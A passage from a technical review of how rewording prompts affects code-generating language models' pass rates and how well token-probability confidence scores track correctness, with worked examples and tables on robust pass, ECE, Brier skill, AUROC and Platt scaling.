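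A task is lost if the program generated from the original prompt passes but the program from at least one variant fails. It is gained if the original prompt's program fails but at least one variant's program passes. Wang and colleagues also report robust drop, which is relative degradation calculated with robust pass instead of the perturbed pass@1.

Here is an invented example with ten tasks and two variants of each prompt.

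| Number of tasks | Original | Typo | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 1 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 1 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 1 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 1 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 2 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The pass rate is 60% for every wording, so relative degradation is 0 for both the typo and the paraphrase. But only four tasks pass with both variants, so robust pass is 40% and robust drop is 33%. Two tasks were lost and two gained, which makes robust relative 40%. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that wording makes no difference to this model.

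StarCoder may be a real case of results on individual tasks changing while the overall score stays the same. In *NLPerturbator*, its pass@1 on HumanEval was 33.9% both with the original prompts and with doubled words. One of those changes doubled the word "it" in the `count_distinct_characters` prompt. The published output for the original prompt is correct, and the one for the changed prompt is incorrect. If that pair is typical of the task, gains on other tasks must have offset the loss.

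ReCode's results show many changes in both directions. CodeGen-16B, an open-weight model from 2022, solved 50 of the 164 HumanEval tasks with the original descriptions. It solved 21 with every altered description, and 58 tasks were lost or gained. As many as 29 of those may have been gains. The test was severe because the model had to solve a task with all 50 altered prompts, five variants for each of ten kinds of change. Robust pass can only fall or stay the same as variants are added, so figures from studies with different numbers of variants are hard to compare.

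Chance also lowers robust pass. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving a task on any attempt, whatever the wording. The chance that five attempts all succeed is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which would look like a robust drop of 34%. Rabbi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.2, and some of their five variants were identical because the method had nothing else to change. Any difference between programs from identical prompts is sampling noise. To separate noise from the effect of wording, researchers also have to run the unaltered prompt five times.

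### How much rewording hurts generated code

In the 2024 paper *NLPerturbator*, Chen and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 6 to 15.5 billion parameters, generating 15 programs per prompt. The average effect over all kinds of prompt change was small, with pass@1 falling from 31.8% to 30.9% on HumanEval and from 47.1% to 46.2% on MBPP. The abstract reports an average decrease of 4.8% to 6.1%, but that is the relative decrease for a single kind of change, turning an instruction into a question. This change also produced the largest fall, from 19.7% to 15.6% for InCoder on MBPP. WizardCoder wrote a correct function to find whether a number's parity is odd when the request began with "Write", but swapped `True` and `False` when it began with "Can you write".

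Liu, Foundjem and colleagues found instead that models were most robust to sentence-level changes and less robust to single-word changes. The two studies used different models and different kinds of change, so neither ranking is likely to hold in general.

The multi-language study found larger effects, mainly because it required models to succeed on several variants at once. The table shows how often the study's two strongest models passed the larger test suites when given altered descriptions.

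| Model | Language | Original | At least 3 of 5 variants | All 5 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magicoder-7B | Java | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Magicoder-7B | C++ | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Magicoder-7B | JavaScript | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Java | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | C++ | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | JavaScript | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

These models score 3 to 8 percentage points lower when they must succeed on at least three of five wordings, and 18 to 28 points lower when they must succeed on all five. Models therefore often fail on one or two wordings of a task they usually solve. Sampling noise would likely produce this pattern, though sensitivity to wording could too.

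Rabbi and colleagues also report a drop of about 90%, but that figure is for InCoder-1B, a small model whose pass rate in Java started at 0.02, or about three of 164 tasks. They call Java the most resilient of the three languages, although Qwen2.5-Coder's performance fell more in Java than in the other two when descriptions changed. Having a model repair the damaged description before writing code helped only slightly with simple errors, and sometimes made results worse when the change involved meaning.

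### Predicting output and revising code

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tests more recent models on a different task. It uses CruxEval, a benchmark in which a model reads a short Python function and an input, then predicts what the function returns. Each question has one right answer, which avoids most of the doubts about test suites. The researchers could also run each altered function to confirm that it still returned the same value.

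They altered the functions by rewriting code and by renaming identifiers. The rewrites included turning `for` loops into `while` loops, swapping the two sides of a comparison and inserting code that never runs. The new names were common identifiers from popular Python projects and were unlikely to fit their new context.

| Model | Original | Rewritten | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.24% | 95.79% | 98.37% |
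| GPT-5.2 | 99.24% | 76.40% | 75.75% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.20% | 87.92% | 93.88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 66.13% | 61.66% | 61.25% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had the same score on the original benchmark, so that score did not reflect the difference in their fragility. A model's strength alone evidently does not determine how fragile it is.

The reason for GPT-5.2's drop in accuracy is unclear. When Spiess and colleagues left the code unchanged and added instructions to track types and consider exceptions, its accuracy on the original inputs dropped from 99.12% to 76.17%, about the same as after renaming. Its near-perfect score seems to have depended on the exact published form of the questions. Memorised benchmark answers would explain that, but the researchers suggest that GPT-5.2 may have done poorly compared with GPT-5 Nano because compressing the smaller model made it less sensitive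 to small changes. They also ran the commercial models at their default settings, which may allow different amounts of reasoning.

One part of the study shows how easily a prompt's wording can cause wrong answers. When an input makes a function crash, the right answer is the name of the error. With the standard prompt, which asks for a value and never mentions errors, GPT-5.2 was right 15% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 49%. Adding an instruction and an example about errors raised these scores to 81% and 98%.

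Models that revise code can be fragile too. In *Consistent or Sensitive?*, Pirouzkhah, Serbout and Bacchelli (2026) tested five tools that revise a Java method in response to a reviewer's comment, using data from 2,032 real reviews. In one example, the reviewer asks for a check that a user profile exists before the method saves it. The researchers wrapped the method in a block that catches any error and immediately raises it again. This doesn't change the method's behaviour, so the tool should still add the same check.

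Across nine kinds of edit, the number of correct revisions fell by up to 45.3%. Edits that reorganised the code's logic caused the largest drops, especially when they were close to the lines under review. But the study's design exaggerates the loss in two ways. A revision counted as correct only if its text exactly matched the human one, so a different but equally good revision counted as wrong. The study also tested each tool only on methods it had already revised correctly, so its score could only fall.

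### When the output should change

When a perturbation changes the prompt's meaning, the code must be tested against the new requirements. If the prompt for `count_distinct_characters` now treats capital and small letters as different, a model that still uses `lower()` looks stable but is wrong. Its program would pass the original tests, so the new tests need at least one input for which the old and new requirements call for different outputs, such as `xyzXYZ`. The same applies when a prompt swaps the names of two Python functions, making previously correct code wrong.

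In *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson generate new tests along with the new prompts. One of their 60 templates is for summing the even integers between two positions in a list. Each pair of positions makes a different task, and the software inserts that pair into the prompt, the tests and a reference solution. A generated program must pass the tests and match the reference solution's output on random inputs. If a question is ambiguous, they advise rewriting it or leaving the ambiguous point out of the tests.

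Honarvar and colleagues collected 1.32 million responses from 22 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. On many templates, a model succeeded with some numbers and failed with others. Since the versions of a template should be about equally difficult, the researchers take such gaps as evidence that the model hasn't learned the general method, though they acknowledge that randomness in the output also plays a part.

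Spiess and colleagues wrote ten new inputs for each of 684 CruxEval functions, so that the model had to work out a new answer each time. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 99.4% of the outputs correctly and got all ten right for 97.2% of the functions. GPT-5.2 predicted 79.6% correctly but got all ten right for only 56.1% of the functions. If its errors had been spread at random, it would have got all ten right for only about 10%, so its mistakes were concentrated in particular functions.

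## Why confidence and correctness can separate

Most programming tasks have many correct solutions, and a model succeeds if it writes any of them. Its chance of success under a prompt x is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all the correct programs:

P(correct | x) = Σ P(y | x)

where the sum runs over every correct program y. A likelihood score describes only the one program the model wrote. A new wording can move probability from one program to another, so the score and the sum can change by different amounts or in opposite directions.

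Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give a general form of this identity. They group all possible outputs by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong to the same class, and add up the probabilities within each class. The natural way to group programs is by behaviour, but no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs always behave alike. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) therefore puts two programs in the same class if they return identical outputs on a set of test inputs.

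*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes the underlying problem for ordinary language. Probabilities must add up to 1, so if "computer" and "PC" both answer a question, each takes probability from the other. A correct answer with many synonyms can therefore score lower than a wrong answer with none.

### Three programs and three wordings

Suppose a model can write only three programs for `count_distinct_characters`. Program A is `return len(set(string.lower()))`, B is the same line with `upper()`, and C leaves out the case conversion. For English text, A and B are correct and C is wrong. The probabilities in the table are invented.

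| Prompt | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | Chance of a correct program | Most probable program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.85 | A, 0.80 |
| First rewording | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.85 | B, 0.45 |
| Second rewording | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.08 | C, 0.92 |

The first rewording might mention capital letters, which would make `upper()` a more natural choice. The probability of the top program falls from 0.80 to 0.45, but the model is as likely as before to write a correct program. Under the second rewording, the top program's probability rises to 0.92, while the chance of a correct program falls to 0.08.

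Correcting for length makes these changes look smaller but doesn't reverse them. If each program has 20 tokens, the normalised likelihoods of the three top programs are 0.989, 0.961 and 0.996, so the wrong program still scores highest.

Grouping programs by behaviour corrects the score for the first rewording, where A and B together still have 0.85. It doesn't help with the second, where the largest group is C alone, with 0.92.

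If the new prompt requires the program to distinguish uppercase from lowercase letters but the model's output probabilities stay the same, program A still has a probability of 0.80. The chance of a correct program falls from 0.85 to 0.15 because only program C is now correct.

*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a real output with both harmless and harmful alternatives. A Llama model was tracking football players as they swapped positions. It began its final sentence with "At", which had a probability of only 0.252, but the alternatives "After" (0.222) and "Now" (0.173) led to the same answer. In an earlier step, the model gave "left" a probability of 0.773 and "right" 0.222. That choice determined the answer, and "left" was wrong.

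### Why greedy output can stay the same

Under greedy decoding, a token can lose much of its probability without changing the program. Suppose the full stop that leads to `lower()` has a probability of 0.95, and the only alternative, a closing bracket, has 0.05. If a new wording lowers the full stop's probability to 0.55, the bracket's rises to 0.45, and greedy decoding still picks the full stop. As long as no other token changes, the program and its test results stay the same.

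The table extends this example to the case where the model assigns probability 1 to every other token and the program passes only if it contains the full stop.

| Probability of the full stop | Greedy choice and its probability | Greedy result | Pass rate when sampling at temperature 1 | Pass rate when sampling at temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Full stop, 0.95 | Pass | 95% | About 100% |
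| 0.55 | Full stop, 0.55 | Pass | 55% | 73% |
| 0.45 | Bracket, 0.55 | Fail | 45% | 27% |
| 0.05 | Bracket, 0.95 | Fail | 5% | About 0% |

When the probability of the full stop drops from 0.55 to 0.45, the greedy result changes from correct to wrong, but confidence is 0.55 in both cases. If the probability of the full stop then falls to 0.05, confidence returns to 0.95 and the program is still wrong.

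With sampling, by contrast, every change in the probabilities changes the pass rate. A fall from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the pass rate unchanged under greedy decoding, but lowers it by 27 percentage points at temperature 0.2 and 40 points at temperature 1. A robustness test that uses greedy decoding can therefore show no effect on correctness from a wording that would cause many more failures for someone who samples.

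*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) shows that a greedy choice changes exactly when some rival's logit gains more on the top token's logit than the original gap between them. In the example, the gap starts at ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. When the full stop's probability falls to 0.55, the gap is 0.20, so the bracket has gained 2.74, slightly too little to change the choice.

*Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) extends the argument to a whole output. If two runs have written the same tokens so far, they will also write the same next token as long as their logits differ little compared with the gap at that step. Both papers are about numerical differences between runs of the same prompt. The same single-token condition applies when a rewording shifts the logits, although a rewording can shift them much further.

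Most tokens in greedy output can lose some probability and still be chosen. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) measured the gap between the top two logits at 30,000 positions in greedy output and found a median of 3.0, which would give the top token a probability of 0.95 if there were only one alternative. Only 1.1% of the gaps were 0.023 or smaller, but at that rate a 100-token program contains about one near-tie.

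Near-ties are hard to avoid in long outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths problems with greedy decoding. Rounding differences between computing set-ups changed more than 90% of the outputs at low numerical precision and 2.2% at high precision.

Greedy decoding doesn't always produce the most probable program either. Suppose A has a probability of 0.30, B 0.25 and C 0.45. The full stop, which leads to A or B, has a probability of 0.55, so greedy decoding selects it and then produces A, although C is the most probable. The result here is correct by luck. *Inside-Out* (2025), which studies factual questions, points out that the reverse also happens, when a model writes a wrong answer despite giving correct ones a higher likelihood.

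### Two parts of a change in likelihood

If a new prompt x₂ leads the model to write B instead of A, the change in log-likelihood has two parts:

log P(B | x₂) − log P(A | x₁) = [log P(A | x₂) − log P(A | x₁)] + [log P(B | x₂) − log P(A | x₂)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new prompt on the old program, and the second is the effect of switching programs. To measure the first, researchers give the model the new prompt followed by the old program and read off the token probabilities, without generating anything. For the first rewording in the toy example, the result is

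−0.575 = −0.693 + 0.118

The new prompt halves A's probability, and switching to B recovers a little of the loss. For the second rewording, where the output changes from A to C, it is

0.14 = −2.77 + 2.91

The old program has lost nearly all its probability to a different one, although the total makes the change look small. Switching raised the likelihood in both cases, so the split doesn't show whether the switch did any harm. Only tests can show that B works and C doesn't.

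The sizes of the two parts depend on the order of the steps. For the first rewording, switching programs under the old prompt and then changing the prompt gives about −2.77 for the switch and 2.20 for the prompt. The total is the same in either order, so anyone who reports the split has to state which order they used. If the program stays the same, as it often does with greedy decoding, the switching part is zero in either order.

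*POSIX* (2024) presents an index of prompt sensitivity that uses the same comparison as the first bracket. The index is based on the assumption that if a model isn't sensitive to wording, the probability of its original response will stay about the same under a new prompt with the same intent. By design, the index doesn't measure whether the response is correct. In the toy example, the fall in A's probability from 0.80 to 0.40 would count as sensitivity, even though the chance of a correct program hasn't changed.

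Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an explanation for why the same token gets different probabilities under prompts with the same meaning. They treat the model as a smooth function of its hidden states. For a small difference between the hidden states h₀ and h₁ of two prompts, the change in a token's log-probability is approximately limited by

|Δ log P| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

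where the gradient measures how strongly the log-probability responds to the hidden state. If the model brought prompts with the same meaning closer together as it processed them, the limit would shrink towards zero. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the distance instead grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones.

A high limit allows a large change but doesn't prove that one occurs. Liu and Chu provide better evidence from an experiment. They forced the distance to zero at one layer, which consistently reduced sensitivity. The models they tested had at most 4 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were multiple-choice questions.

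### The pull of familiar code

The second rewording in the toy example makes the wrong program very likely, which could happen if the new wording resembles a more common task. `len(set(string))` is a standard way to count distinct items in Python, so a model might assign it high probability when the prompt reads like an ordinary counting exercise, even if the prompt also says to ignore case.

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, measured this pull directly. They took 1,000 Python functions from GitHub and preceded each with a line that swapped two built-in functions. After `len, print = print, len`, for example, a program has to call `print` to get a length. They compared the likelihood of the original code, which the swap made wrong, with that of a version adapted to the swap. Every model they tested this way gave the wrong code a higher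 likelihood. In the GPT-3 and OPT families, the difference was generally greater for larger models.

These models are very old and the swap is artificial, but the result doesn't depend on the decoding method because the experiment compared the likelihoods of two fixed programs. The line with the swap made the familiar program wrong without making it less likely than the correct one.

In one example from *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks* (2025), the prompt asked for the two medians of two unsorted arrays, but all five models wrote code to find the single median of two sorted arrays, a well-known exercise. Familiarity can also help a model write a correct program from a damaged prompt, if enough of the prompt remains to suggest the task. All five models solved another standard exercise, reversing the digits of an integer, from a fragment ending in "Given a signed 32-bit integ".

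Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, tested newer models on a larger scale. They changed one piece of logic in the reference solution to each of 1,518 tasks and generated a new prompt to match. Their index multiplies the similarity between a model's new answers and the original solutions by the relative drop in pass rate. The index is high only if the model keeps writing code similar to the original solutions and fails more often.

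On the easier benchmark, MBPP+, the index fell from 0.072 for the smallest general-purpose Qwen2.5 model to 0 for the largest, with 32 billion parameters. On the harder BigCodeBench, it remained substantial even for the largest model. Larger models' answers were often just as similar to the original solutions, but these models were better at making the small edit that the new task required. The study didn't measure token probabilities, and a high index doesn't prove that a model had memorised the original solution.

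### What next-token training rewards

In next-token training, a model reads existing text and receives a penalty of −log p for each token, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty for a whole program is its negative log-likelihood, which is calculated without running the program.

Suppose the training text contains program A, and the model gives A, B and C the original probabilities of 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. The penalty is −ln 0.80 = 0.22. Moving all of C's probability to B would raise the model's chance of writing a correct program from 0.85 to 1, but the penalty would still be 0.22. Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Tokens* that training counts any departure from the reference text as an error, even if the alternative means the same thing.

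Over many examples, the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation appears in the training text. If 15% of programmers who faced a similar description wrote C, the best prediction gives C a probability of 15%, whether or not C works. Rathnasuriya and Yang attribute confident failures partly to training that optimises token prediction rather than confidence in working code. On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama's failing programs had a higher average token probability (0.956) than its passing ones (0.943).

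Nakkiran's team shows that next-token training can, as a by-product, produce calibrated confidence in what an answer means, however it is worded. Suppose that on some set of questions a model gives 70% of its probability to its most likely answer, counting all the ways to phrase it, but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of all those phrasings would reduce the training loss, so a well-trained model should already have made that adjustment. The team proves that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the loss.

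The rest of their explanation is a conjecture, with partial proofs, that training finds the adjustment if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. In more than 650 evaluations on trivia and maths questions, models with only next-token training were usually well calibrated when they answered directly. Calibration was often poor after further training that rewarded preferred responses, and on maths problems when the models reasoned in writing first.

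Nakkiran and colleagues didn't test code, and their conditions may not hold for it. Most models used for programming have had further training, and a model may not settle how a program will behave until it has written part of it. But *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes on hidden states from before the first output token and could predict success on maths and programming tasks. Some of the needed information therefore exists before the model starts writing, although it may not affect the token probabilities just because a probe can find it.

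Some training runs the model's programs and rewards the ones that work. When Zhang and colleagues trained models further on BigCodeBench, imitating reference solutions improved accuracy on the original tasks but could substantially raise their index on held-out tasks. Reinforcement learning that rewarded functionally correct code gave a better trade-off. But rewarding a model for passing tests doesn't directly teach it to be less confident when its code fails.

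### Should confidence stay the same after a rewording?

If two prompts ask for the same thing, it seems confidence should be the same for both. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) make the strongest case for this in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They define a model's belief as the probability it assigns to an answer being correct. In a coherent system of beliefs, that probability depends on what the question and answer mean, so a paraphrase can't change it.

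Doubling the word "it" in the prompt doesn't change whether a fixed program, A, meets the requirements of `count_distinct_characters`. Someone who gave A a 90% chance of being correct before the typo should still give it 90% afterwards. If the new wording changes the requirements or makes them less clear, the belief may reasonably change.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) compares confidence across prompts only when the answers mean the same thing. On factual questions, most of the ten confidence scores tested were stable across prompts, but most also changed little when the answer's meaning changed. Stability alone is therefore weak evidence of a score's quality, because a score that doesn't depend on the answer would be perfectly stable but useless for choosing between programs.

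A forecast of the model's own success is different, because it covers whatever program the model will write next. If the pass rate is 80% under the original prompt and 50% under a rewording, a forecast calibrated for each prompt must also fall from 80% to 50%, even though the lower pass rate may be a fault in the model. A forecast that stayed at 80% would be 30 percentage points too high under the new wording. A forecast of 65% for both prompts would be calibrated on average if people used them equally often, but it would be wrong by 15 points for each.

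*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) sampled 30 answers to each question and trained models to predict whether they would answer correctly. If 20 answers were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question marked as known and 10 marked as unknown, so the best prediction was about a 67% chance of a correct answer. If rewording the question reduced the correct answers to 15, the best prediction with the same method would be 50%.

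Without such training, models' forecasts tend to be too high. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its overall success rate, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve.

Agreement among samples is often used to measure a model's belief about correctness, but it directly measures what the model tends to write. Matta and colleagues note that treating the two as equal requires an explicit assumption. When they paraphrased factual questions, agreement scores changed by an average of 0.163, which they count as a failure of invariance. Some of that change is probably noise, since each score came from only 16 samples. For an answer the model gives half the time, scores from two independent sets of 16 samples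 would differ by about 0.14 on average even if the wording had no effect.

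## How to measure whether confidence tracks correctness

If a model gives each of 100 programs a confidence of 80% and 80 of them pass, its confidence is right on average but doesn't help identify the 20 that fail. Calibration is how closely confidence levels match pass rates, and discrimination is how well confidence ranks passing programs above failing ones. A score can have one without the other, so two studies of the same score can reach opposite conclusions if one measures calibration and the other measures discrimination. Most studies that apply these measures to code use the original prompts, so they show that the measures give conflicting results but not how rewording a prompt changes the conflict.

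### Five measures

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort programs into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. They take the difference between average confidence and pass rate in each bin, ignore its sign, and average over the bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |pass rate_b − average confidence_b|

where bin b holds n_b of the n programs. Suppose 50 programs have an average confidence of 0.95 and 40 of them pass, while another 50 have an average of 0.65 and 30 pass. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10. The result depends on where the bins begin and end, and errors in opposite directions within a bin cancel out.

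The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (confidence − outcome)²

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so lower scores are better. If a model leaves `lower()` out of `count_distinct_characters` and assigns the failing program a confidence of 0.95, the squared error is 0.95² ≈ 0.90. At a confidence of 0.60, it would be 0.36.

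A forecaster who knows nothing about individual programs can always predict the overall pass rate, p. This gives a Brier score of p(1 − p), which serves as the reference for the Brier skill score:

skill = 1 − Brier score / [p(1 − p)]

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, always predicting the pass rate has a skill of 0, and anything worse has negative skill. Useful forecasts can have low skill. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) mentions that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

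AUROC is the fraction of all pairs of one passing and one failing program in which the passing program has the higher confidence, with a tie counted as half. It depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged.

Accuracy at a given coverage is the pass rate of the programs a user keeps when accepting only those with the highest confidence. At 10% coverage, the user keeps the top tenth and rejects the rest. Plotting accuracy at several levels of coverage gives a coverage curve. If confidence is informative, accuracy should rise as coverage shrinks.

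### Good on one measure, bad on another

The table shows five invented ways of assigning confidence to 100 programs, of which 50 pass. If programs tie on confidence, the last column gives the expected result of choosing among them at random.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | Skill | AUROC | Pass rate of the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 for every program | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
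| 0.96 for passing programs, 0.95 for failing ones | 0.46 | 0.45 | −0.81 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.51 for passing programs, 0.55 for failing ones | 0.03 | 0.27 | −0.09 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.80 for 40 passing and 10 failing, 0.20 for the rest | 0 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.95 for 10 failing, 0.85 for all 50 passing, 0.15 for 40 failing | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0% |

Scores of 0.96 for passing programs and 0.95 for failing ones separate the two groups perfectly, but their ECE and skill are very poor because half the programs fail. Scores of 0.51 for passing programs and 0.55 for failing ones rank every failing program above every passing one, but their ECE is low because all 100 programs fall into the same bin, where the errors cancel. The last set of scores has the highest skill in the table and a good AUROC, but the ten programs with the highest scores all fail.

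The Brier score can also look good because almost all programs fail. If 5% of programs pass, always predicting 5% gives a score of about 0.05. When a rewording lowers the pass rate from 90% to 50%, the reference score from always predicting the pass rate rises from 0.09 to 0.25. The model's Brier score is therefore likely to rise even if its confidence ranks the programs as well as before.

### Correcting the scale

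When a score ranks programs well but its values are too high or too low, researchers can rescale it using programs they have already tested. The usual method, Platt scaling, converts a score s into a probability:

adjusted confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(A × s + B))

A and B are the numbers that best fit the known test results. If A is positive, the order of the programs stays the same, and so does AUROC. If the score carries no information about correctness, the best fit has A near 0 and every program gets a confidence of roughly the overall pass rate, so the ECE is close to 0. Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse", because all the programs end up in a single bin.

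Their 2024 study was an early test of these measures on code generated by GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, all long superseded. Only 52% of line completions with an average token probability above 90% passed their tests. Rescaling cut the average ECE across all scores and tasks from 0.32 to 0.03, but many of the rescaled scores had no skill, and the team leaves out the ECE wherever skill is below 0.05.

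GPT-3.5's results on HumanEval show that an unadjusted ECE can be misleading. One baseline was program length, scaled so that the shortest program scored 0 and the longest 1.

| Score | ECE before rescaling | Skill before | Skill after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.63 | −1.70 | 0.15 |
| Average token probability | 0.23 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| Program length | 0.15 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

Length had the lowest ECE of the six scores tested on these programs, although it does not estimate probability. Sequence likelihood had by far the highest ECE, probably because the likelihood of a whole function is close to zero, while 65% of the functions passed. After rescaling corrected this mismatch, sequence likelihood had the most skill. Length alone had none, so sequence likelihood must have carried some information beyond program length. With only 164 tasks, the values are uncertain.

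Rescaling needs test results from the setting where people will use the score. In the 2024 study, rescaling sometimes needed more than 64 tested programs to give positive skill. A and B also transferred badly between kinds of task. Fitting them to sequence likelihoods of single lines and applying them to whole functions lowered average skill from 0.12 to −1.28.

### Overconfident failures in four small models

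The most detailed recent study of these measures is by Rathnasuriya and Yang (October 2026). They tested instruction-tuned versions of CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenCoder, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The tasks came from HumanEval+, MBPP+ (378 introductory problems with strengthened tests) and BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks that use 139 libraries). Pass rates ranged from 34% to 78% on HumanEval+ and 46% to 71% on MBPP+, but only 6.5% to 24% on BigCodeBench.

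One study first compared 17 scores available after a model has generated code, including token likelihood, entropy, disagreement among up to ten samples and a language-model judge's assessment. The best score for each pairing of a model with HumanEval+ or MBPP+ had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696. The comparison excluded BigCodeBench because some models had so few passing programs that AUROC would have been unstable.

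No single score was consistently best. A score measuring how much the program's probability depends on the prompt reached 0.681 for Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval+, but 0.506 for CodeLlama on the same tasks. The judge scored between 0.507 and 0.631. Picking the best of 17 scores after seeing the results makes that score look somewhat better than it is.

Six other scores used only the prompt, before the model had written any code. Most were close to guessing, but entropy at the end of the prompt reached 0.70 for CodeLlama on HumanEval+, higher than any of the 17 scores based on the programs CodeLlama wrote. That entropy can't reflect a mistake in the code, so it presumably reflects the difficulty of the task.

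The average token probabilities show why ranking is hard. Each cell gives the average for passing programs, then for failing ones.

| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.962, 0.956 | 0.925, 0.919 | 0.943, 0.956 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.951, 0.943 | 0.944, 0.938 | 0.913, 0.909 |
| OpenCoder | 0.956, 0.948 | 0.924, 0.922 | 0.936, 0.934 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.947, 0.935 | 0.901, 0.881 | 0.897, 0.920 |

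CodeLlama's confidence gap of 0.006 between passing and failing programs on HumanEval+ is statistically significant, but the standard deviation within each group is at least twice as large, so the groups overlap heavily. On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder had higher confidence in failing programs than in passing ones. Looking only at the least confident tenth of each program's tokens didn't help. For CodeLlama on BigCodeBench, the average confidence of those tokens was 0.730 in failing programs and 0.602 in passing ones.

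The study doesn't explain this reversal. Qwen2.5-Coder did about as well as DeepSeek-Coder on the two simpler benchmarks but solved only 8% of BigCodeBench, compared with 21% for DeepSeek-Coder. Some of its failures may therefore be unusual, such as repetitive output, which could have very high token probabilities. Sorting the failures by cause would test this.

### What happens when users accept only confident programs

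Coverage curves show how accuracy changes when only a model's most confident programs are accepted. On MBPP+, accepting the most confident 10% of CodeLlama's programs raised accuracy from 46% to 66%, and accepting the most confident 25% of Qwen2.5-Coder's raised it from 66% to 80%. OpenCoder had the highest overall accuracy of the four models, 71%, but its accuracy was still 71% at 10% coverage and only 67% at 25%. These figures are imprecise. At 10% coverage, each is based on only 38 programs and has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

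On BigCodeBench, none of the most confident 10% of programs from CodeLlama or Qwen2.5-Coder passed. For CodeLlama, none of the most confident 25% passed either. A random selection of the same size, 285 programs, would contain about 19 that pass.

### A large improvement with almost no skill

CodeLlama's results on BigCodeBench also show why a Brier score needs a reference. Before rescaling, its average token probability had a Brier score of 0.856. More than 93% of the programs failed, and a failing program with the average confidence of 0.956 has a squared error of 0.956² = 0.914, so failures account for nearly the whole score.

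Rathnasuriya and Yang then applied Platt scaling. They fitted it to 80% of the programs, applied it to the remaining 20%, and repeated this until every program had an adjusted score. The Brier score fell sharply to 0.061, but always predicting the 6.5% pass rate gives nearly the same score (0.065 × 0.935, or about 0.061), so skill was only about 0.001.

Rescaling therefore corrected CodeLlama's overconfidence, but the rescaled confidence barely helped predict which programs would pass. A second method, isotonic regression, fits a curve that can bend at any point but never changes direction, and it gave a skill of −0.002. On MBPP+, CodeLlama's Brier score similarly fell from 0.459 to 0.248, and its skill was again about 0.001. The study's highest skill after rescaling was 0.041, for Qwen2.5-Coder's least confident tokens on MBPP+.

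A score can contain a usable pattern even when its skill is near 0. If someone knew in advance that none of CodeLlama's BigCodeBench programs in the top quarter by score would pass, they could predict 0% for that quarter and 8.8% for the rest, but skill would still be only about 0.02. When nearly all programs fail, ruling out a quarter of them barely improves the Brier score, though it could save a reviewer a lot of time.

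### Instruction tuning changes confidence and discrimination separately

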